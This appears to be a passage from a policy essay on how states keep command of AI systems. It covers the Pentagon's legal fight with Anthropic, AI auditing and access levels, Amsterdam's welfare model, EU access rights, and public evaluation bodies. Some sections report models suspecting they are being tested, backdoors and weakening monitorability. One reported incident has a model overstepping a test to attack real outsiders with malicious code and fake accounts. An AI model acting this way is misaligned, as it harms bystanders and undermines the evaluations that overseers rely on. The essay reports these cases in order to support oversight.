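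The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on the appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March.

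### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". The laws sound alike, but the differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence act that followed a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
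| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws also require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

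Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full ruling, against the two directives and the § 3252 designation. The order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and switch to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit would not suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

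In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and some claims against particular agencies.

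A hearing could have tested the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no means of doing so, and its lawyers later dropped the point and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. If the memo was sincere, senior officials did not know whether their supplier could switch off a model running on their own systems. They could probably have found out in one conversation with Anthropic's engineers or their own.

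A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words their dictionary meanings, so that "manipulate" meant skilfully to arrange, operate or control, and "deny" meant to decline to grant. On this reading a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive, because the definition, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote kill switch mattered little, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority also held that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a complete break to less intrusive measures, which would have required a slow inquiry into each contractor's uses of Claude. Any failure to give early notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the government's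 materials and replied, and Hegseth still refused on 3 June to reconsider.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something underhand because it ends a list containing "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Otherwise, she argued, any contractor willing and able to enforce an unwelcome restriction becomes a national security risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes the same complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's account of the threats it had in mind favours a narrower reading. Henderson's reading of the list seems more persuasive than the majority's. The majority's strongest textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing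 "an adversary" in the older law, which suggests that it meant to cover more people, but not necessarily more kinds of conduct.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, since the definition there is narrower. The judges do disagree about motive, as Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin concluded that the government was making an example of a critic. Each could be right about a different measure. The refused term is a good explanation of why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not of why a firm that sells boots to the army should be forbidden to use Claude for its payroll.

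For now, the § 4713 exclusion stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to shun the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

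### The case for the government

Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but none of them chose Anthropic's leaders. It is therefore hard to see why the company's view of a lawful operation should prevail over the government's. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

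Two episodes illustrate the worry. Michael stated that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and it may well have been one, but a commander who has to telephone a company during an operation has lost command of the tool. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record say that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it. Still, a military planner who hears that a supplier is asking questions about a past raid will reasonably wonder whether it will object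 to a future one.

Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. A military will fall behind if it refuses all new versions, but accepting them lets the supplier retrain the military's tool every few months, which risks what Wei and Shu call policy injection.

This argument fully justifies the Pentagon in not wanting to depend on Claude, but it is a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as uniquely dangerous. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and decide whether to deploy it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Testing a model on expected requests can't rule out that it will refuse an unexpected one, but that is true of every supplier's model. A limit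 stated in a contract is also easier to plan around than one nobody has mentioned.

Another problem with the phrase "any lawful use" is that, in practice, the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court may not consider the matter for years, if ever. If no law addresses a new technique, using it counts as lawful, even if the legislature never considered it. The government can answer that Congress, not Anthropic, should fill that gap. That is a good reason for Anthropic not to make the rule for everyone, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to supply its AI for such uses in the meantime.

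### The case for the supplier

Sellers often decline a buyer's terms. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions that had applied for about two years, and the Pentagon sought to change them. Anthropic did not threaten to cut off a service in use. The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers, as Hegseth himself said at the February meeting.

Even AFPI accepts that a company may turn the government down, so the disagreement is over what the government may do in response. Hegseth's post went further than ending a contract. It would have made Anthropic lose every customer that also sold to the military, whatever the customer used Claude for, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised this. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and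 Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had a stake in that estimate, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

Even the surviving designation affects work it does not formally cover. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find it cheaper to stop using Claude altogether than to prove which projects never used it.

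Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaces Anthropic must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The supplier's case is weakest where the state has no real alternative. If only one company could supply a model good enough for some essential task, or if all the leading companies adopted the same limit, the state could not buy elsewhere, and private firms would in effect be setting national defence policy. In 2026 OpenAI was ready to step in, but with so few leading developers, a state could still find itself without an alternative.

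The two limits also deserve different treatment. The objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, and it came from the people who had trained the model and watched it fail. A state that wants command of its tools should welcome such a warning, even if it then runs its own tests and disagrees. The objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Anthropic thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it was mostly about how a government should treat its citizens, a question on which Anthropic has no special expertise.

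### Three powers

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating three state powers as one: choosing not to buy from a supplier, dictating the terms on which it must sell, and punishing it for refusing. The government used or threatened to use all three within about two weeks.

| Measure | Power |
|---|---|
| Ordering Claude off Pentagon systems within 180 days | Choosing not to buy |
| Barring contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work | Choosing not to buy, applied to the supply chain |
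| Threatening to compel supply under the Defense Production Act | Dictating terms |
| Ordering every agency to stop using Claude permanently | Choosing not to buy in form, but punishment according to Lin |
| Barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Punishing refusal |

To have command over the AI it uses, a state must be able to refuse to buy a system, and that power has to extend to its contractors. If the Pentagon removed Claude from its own computers but an integrator still used it to prepare the same intelligence summaries, the Pentagon would not have stopped relying on it. This was one of the government's better arguments in court, although Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors. Even with the legal power to stop using Claude, the Pentagon could not do so immediately, so it wanted six more months of service from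 Anthropic, which it had just called a threat.

A buyer that sets its own requirements is not yet dictating terms to its suppliers. Hegseth's January memo told officials what to ask for, and any company could say no. To keep command, a state must be able to get what it has lawfully decided it needs from somebody, whether another supplier or its own engineers. It must also know a supplier's limits before it buys, and the supplier must not change them during the contract or start enforcing them during an operation. These are matters for negotiation, preferably before anyone depends on the system. The Pentagon was not well prepared for that. It published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the quarrel with Anthropic, which broke out within five months of the guide, left the Pentagon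 with a conflicted strategy.

A state might need to force an unwilling company to supply a model if the task were essential and nobody else could perform it. A statute should define when this is allowed, and a court should be able to review the decision. Even then, the state would have less control than it might hope for. Checking that a resentful developer's model works as well as it could is much harder than measuring the plate that a steel mill has been compelled to deliver, so the state would have to rely on the goodwill of a company it had coerced.

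A state can keep command of the AI systems it uses without the power to punish a supplier for refusing to allow a particular use. Suppose the invented benefits office wants its triage system to stop payments without a caseworker's approval, and its supplier's terms forbid this. The office can accept the limit or move to a supplier without that rule. If the minister also bars every government contractor from dealing with the first supplier, the office won't sort claims any faster or more accurately. The state does need penalties for a supplier that lies about its product, sabotages it or breaks its contract, but American law already lets the government suspend and debar contractors, with procedures for hearing their side.

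Punishing Anthropic may deter other companies from refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it would also give them a reason to hide doubts about their systems' reliability. Deterrence is the best argument for punishment, since a company that has watched Anthropic lose its military customers may think hard before refusing the next demand. The Pentagon would appear to gain command, but the state would lose information, because much of what it can know about a system starts with the developer. A commander is better off with a supplier that openly refuses to provide a weapon it thinks unreliable than with one that provides it and hides its doubts. This loss of information is inferred from companies' incentives and has not been measured, though 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened open professional debate about the technology's risks.

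## What an audit can establish

If a developer hides its doubts about a model, its customers have to find the faults themselves. They can do this with an *audit*, which examines a particular system in use to establish what it does and whether it meets stated requirements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word more narrowly. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* separates auditing a model before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. A benefits office needs some of all three because it wants to know how the whole system treats claimants, from the claim form to the coloured label.

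### What the auditor needs

Before an auditor can find out whether the invented benefits office's triage system works, the office must state what "works" means. Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, so the office might require the system to mark no more than one urgent claim in 200 as routine, and to do no worse for claimants in hospital than for anyone else.

The auditor must also know exactly which version made the decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *configuration drift* for changes around a model that make earlier findings out of date. These include new instructions and filters, a newly connected database, or a change in which model gets which request. The office's version record should cover all of these and the integrator's rule for the flag.

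If the office runs an open-weight model, its staff can compute a *hash* of the weights, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If a supplier hosts the model, the office has only the supplier's version name. Its staff can still send the same few hundred test claims every night and compare the answers with last week's, which would catch a large change but could easily miss a small one.

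For each claim, the logs should record the input, the records fetched, the system version, the output and what the caseworker did next. The state should hold these logs itself. Otherwise it must ask the company it is auditing for the evidence, and could lose access to it if the service ends. Because the logs contain medical details, the office also has to limit who reads them and how long it keeps them.

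An auditor cannot tell from the logs whether the system was right, so the office also needs outcome data. Caseworkers soon discover when a claim was wrongly marked urgent, but they may never discover that one was wrongly marked routine unless the claimant complains or someone re-sorts a random sample by hand.

Finally, the auditor needs a right of access, because a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing.

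### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) shaped the debate about auditors' access. With *black-box* access, auditors send queries and read the outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's objections to relying on this: auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs skews the results, and they may mistake what caused an output. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should also have *white-box* access to a model's inner workings and information about how the developer built it.

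*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely than earlier work. It covers tests for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, but most of its reasoning also applies to auditing an AI system in a benefits office.

An auditor who can only query a system can submit pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's age or name, and see whether the label changes. This is a good test for some kinds of discrimination and requires no secrets from the supplier. It is a poor way to find a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. If the auditor can also read the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, they can more easily tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to do it. That text may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in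 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

**Internal scores and settings.** *Grey-box* access includes the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. Two versions of a model might both label a claim "routine", one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.51. An auditor who saw only the labels would not know that the second version might change its answer if the claimant worded the form slightly differently. Access to the filters' responses can also show whether the model left something out of a summary or a filter removed it. But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so the auditor still needs outcome data.

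**Weights and training details.** White-box access lets auditors trace and alter the activity inside the model, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Information about the training data might reveal that it contained hardly any claims from people with rare illnesses. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access allows the most accurate evaluations. But nobody can tell what a model will decide in the future by reading its weights, and the weights contain no information about rules the integrator wrote.

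**Documents and staff** can reveal what the supplier already knows about the model's faults, who approves updates, and whether the company can change the system remotely. The Pentagon's memo about Anthropic raised that last question, which querying the model cannot settle. Documents can be outdated or untrue, so the auditor has to check them against tests and logs.

A contract should list the items the auditor will receive rather than promise "grey-box access", because researchers define access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues place raw reasoning text in the black-box category, while Hurel and colleagues, who base their levels on Charnock's, place it one level higher. Hurel and colleagues also found no agreed meaning of "sufficient access". Their study, which Google supported, does not cover access by government regulators.

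Suppliers have serious reasons to resist audits. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that never releases the weights. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then prepare the model for them. These precautions address most of these concerns, though they take up the supplier's staff time.

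### How much assurance a government can buy

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance according to the auditors' access, time and methods. Their audits cover the whole company, because a developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier variant elsewhere. This is particularly important for governments, which sometimes use special versions with different safeguards. A favourable audit of the public model does not cover those versions.

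| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps, dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Faults in parts not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, compromised monitoring |
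| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 audits at least very difficult and level 4 audits infeasible. They call the costs very uncertain, but a separate level 1 audit of each of the 367 AI uses at the US Department of Veterans Affairs would cost at least $110 million. Agencies could save a great deal by sharing one audit of a common supplier and checking only what differs in their own systems.

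Auditors also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design a new one or repeat one that failed.

### What a clean result proves

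Suppose the auditor checks *n* claims, chosen independently and at random, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

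If an audit of 30,000 claims finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The office handles 4,000 claims a day, or a million in 250 working days, so there could still be up to about 100 failures a year, though the true number may be zero. The bound means only that if the rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such audits would find no failures. A single failure among the 30,000 claims would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

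At 50 claims per person per day, the office's 20 remaining sorters would need six weeks to check 30,000 claims, and they could do no other work in that time. They also have to recognise the failures. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The bound for a small group of claimants is much weaker. If 1% of claims come from people in hospital, the sample contains about 300 of their claims, and the bound for that group is 3/300, or 1%. An office concerned about these claimants should sample more of their claims and report the results separately.

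An update voids the bound on the failure rate because the 30,000 trials tested the old version, though the new one may well be better. If the supplier released an update every six weeks, the sorters would never stop testing. Version pinning gives the office time to use what it has learned. The office can also run both versions on the same claims and check by hand only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 150 of 30,000, one person can check the differences in three days. This comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, so it works only if the office tested the old version properly.

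Unrepresentative cases can also invalidate the bound. Suppose the auditor takes all 30,000 claims from the online form, but 5% of real claims arrive on paper and the system fails on 2% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the supposed bound. Testing 100 small variations of each of 300 claims also produces 30,000 cases, but if the system treats all the variations of a claim alike, they amount to only 300 independent trials.

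### Models that suspect a test

A test is also unrepresentative if being tested changes how the model behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), instead gives 96% as the share of cases in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated at all.

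A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would anywhere else. So the figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour for the evaluators in 96% of the tests. A benefits office also cannot use it to estimate how often the model would suspect a test while summarising an ordinary claim, which looks much less like a test.

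It does mean that AISI had very few cases in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test. If the same proportion held in the benefits audit, only 1,200 of the 30,000 clean trials would be of this kind, and the bound from those alone would be 1 in 400. In a million decisions, that would allow 2,500 failures instead of 100. This count is pessimistic because it discards the other 28,800 trials, but an auditor has no good reason to include them without showing that suspecting a test does not change how the model behaves.

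The missing number is how often the model considers, during real work, that it might be in a test. If it does so in 95% of real tasks too, the thought hardly distinguishes a test from real work, and the test results may carry over quite well. If it does so in 5% of real tasks, the model can often tell the two apart, and a clean test result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work.

Anthropic has come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. It used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model to judge the results. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the second model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.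 The objection seems fair, since an auditor needs to know the direction and size of the effect to correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of their training or because they recognized the test.

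A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a failure in a test than to a clean result.

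The best remedy for a benefits office is to audit real decisions. If the auditor draws a random sample from last week's logs, the model could not have predicted which claims the auditor would check. But the office finds each error only after it has affected a claimant. Logs also contain few unusual events. A military headquarters that audits its analysis tool in peacetime, for example, will have almost no records of how the tool behaves in a war, so it has to rely on exercises, which the model may recognise as exercises.

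### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had nearly everything an auditor could want when it developed Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city had commissioned the system, could inspect the model and had records of past cases. Guo, Geiger and Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

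The city wanted to investigate fewer people while catching more of the applications that contained errors or fraud. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, which scores an applicant by adding up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised the score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and trained the model on the results of about 3,400 past investigations.

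They then compared how often the model flagged applications from different groups for investigation when nothing was wrong with them. It wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch nationals more often than those who were. This happened even though nationality had been left out of the model, presumably because other characteristics were associated with it. The developers corrected the model by *reweighting*, which gives some past cases more influence than others during training. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants then nearly disappeared on the test data.

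In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding those that needed investigation. So even apart from the bias, the system was failing at the job the city had bought it for. In November the city ended the pilot and kept its existing process.

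Part of the reversal may have been chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongful flags in each group. Suppose a pilot includes 100 blameless applicants from each of two groups and wrongly flags 30 in one and 20 in the other. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the pilot could not rule out equal treatment. New applicants may also have differed from the people the city had investigated in the past, whom officials had picked out as suspicious.

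The city was right not to rely on its corrected test results. It had set requirements in advance, the live system did not meet them, and the city could easily stop using it because caseworkers had continued to do the work themselves. A council representing welfare recipients had also opposed the project, arguing that it treated applicants as suspects, and no measure of bias could resolve that objection.

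### Legal rights of access

Amsterdam could examine Smart Check without anyone's permission, but an agency that rents a model usually needs the supplier's permission. The EU's AI Act (2024) gives some public authorities a right to examine a system regardless of the supplier's contract.

Article 74 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The national authorities that enforce the Act may have full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

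Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models such as Claude. It may do so to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested from the provider is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

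Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 74 has little to apply to yet. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, such as benefits decisions, from that date to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. If a public authority already has a high-risk system in service when the duties begin, the system's provider and users have until August 2030 to comply.

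Both articles give their powers to regulators, so a benefits office gets no access of its own under either. The AI Act will require the office to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs under its control. The office must get any logs held by the supplier through its contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. A defence ministry would need such terms most, because the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

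## Independent evaluation capacity

Legal powers of access are of little use to a state whose staff cannot run the tests. *Independent evaluation capacity* means permanent public staff, tools, computing power and access for testing AI models without relying on the supplier's word. The hypothetical benefits office can check its triage system against old claims, but it has no good way to test whether the underlying model would help someone break into the office's network. Several governments have set up central bodies that can run such tests.

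### What an evaluation body needs

Such a body needs seven things, and having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another.

| Part | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Nobody can design a test or spot a misleading result |
| Computing power | There are too few test runs to tell a real change from chance |
| Its own test sets | The supplier can prepare the model for the questions |
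| Secure facilities | Tests harm outsiders or leak secrets, and suppliers stop sharing |
| Access before and after release | Staff can study only the supplier's documents |
| Freedom to publish | Agencies that use the model never learn the result |
| A route to someone who can act | The findings change nothing |

Simula, a Norwegian research centre, has the staff for independent evaluation but worked without access to the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines Anthropic's *system card*, a technical report on how the company built and tested the two models, and compares it with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not set out to evaluate the models themselves, and they could judge only whether Anthropic's claims were clear and checkable, not whether they were true.

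Evaluators can easily underestimate how much computing power they need. In April 2026 Britain's AISI reported that a preview version of Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). This apparent doubling could be due to chance, because two equally capable models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each version, and so four times the computing power, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)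 names computing costs and the pace of releases as two of the main pressures on evaluators.

The newer version also finished AISI's other simulated network, which no model had done before, and this was better evidence of progress. But AISI had only those two networks, so it now needed harder tests. An institute that can't keep writing harder tests will soon be unable to determine which of two strong models is more capable.

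AISI learned about secure facilities from its own failure. In the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, AISI had told the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the supplier's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic blamed both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. AISI has since tightened its containment and monitoring,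 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

AISI published a report on this incident within weeks, though it embarrassed both the institute and a company it relied on for access. But its freedom to publish has limits. Its December report on monitoring includes results for a model codenamed DERWENT without disclosing whose it is, as 凤凰网 notes. Researchers can still learn something from those results, but a ministry cannot use them to choose between suppliers.

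Finally, someone has to act on the findings. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and so far it has mostly relied on developers to do this. When it finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness before release. If the developer disagrees, AISI needs a minister or public buyer who is willing to intervene.

### The main public bodies

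| Body | Position and task | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research body in a ministry, founded in 2023 | Voluntary |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department body, focused on national security since 2025 | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Regulator of general-purpose models | Legal power to require it |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Adviser on cybersecurity | Negotiated with the supplier |

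AISI probably has the most resources of the four. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on studies of more than 30 advanced systems over two years, or about 15 a year. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI released three new models between them on one day in September 2026.

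CAISI has been catching up on access to models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Its 2025 mandate includes looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, according to Hurel and colleagues. This helps American agencies, but a British or Brazilian ministry might also want someone to check American systems for hidden behaviour.

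The AI Office has the strongest legal powers and can fine a company that refuses it access. ENISA has to negotiate for access, and it began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks. It did not then have the newer Mythos 5.1. Europe therefore has good legal rights in one office but little experience of testing the newest models, which is roughly the reverse of Britain's position.

### Washington's first look

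*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes the US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order provides for the US government to preview "covered models" before their release and before any other trusted partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Developers take part voluntarily, at least on paper.

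Early reports of the plan said intelligence agencies would be among the reviewers (Teiss, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*). Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly proposed edits. In August the White House decided not to publish the finished framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that this left allies guessing about it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes worries that American companies outside the briefings, which also knew little about the review, would not volunteer for it.

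The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the threshold secret. If it published the threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry American officials most. But the government could still disclose the review procedure. An allied institute could plan its work much better if it knew how long an American review normally takes, even without knowing what triggers one.

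It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export directive cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which RUSI treats as a reminder that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners for their most capable models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called this voluntary too, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was dictating who got access.

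RUSI objects to criteria that outsiders cannot read, not to governments seeing models early. It contrasts these criteria with the AI Office's powers, which are set out in a published law. A company or a foreign government can challenge a published rule, or at least prepare for it.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

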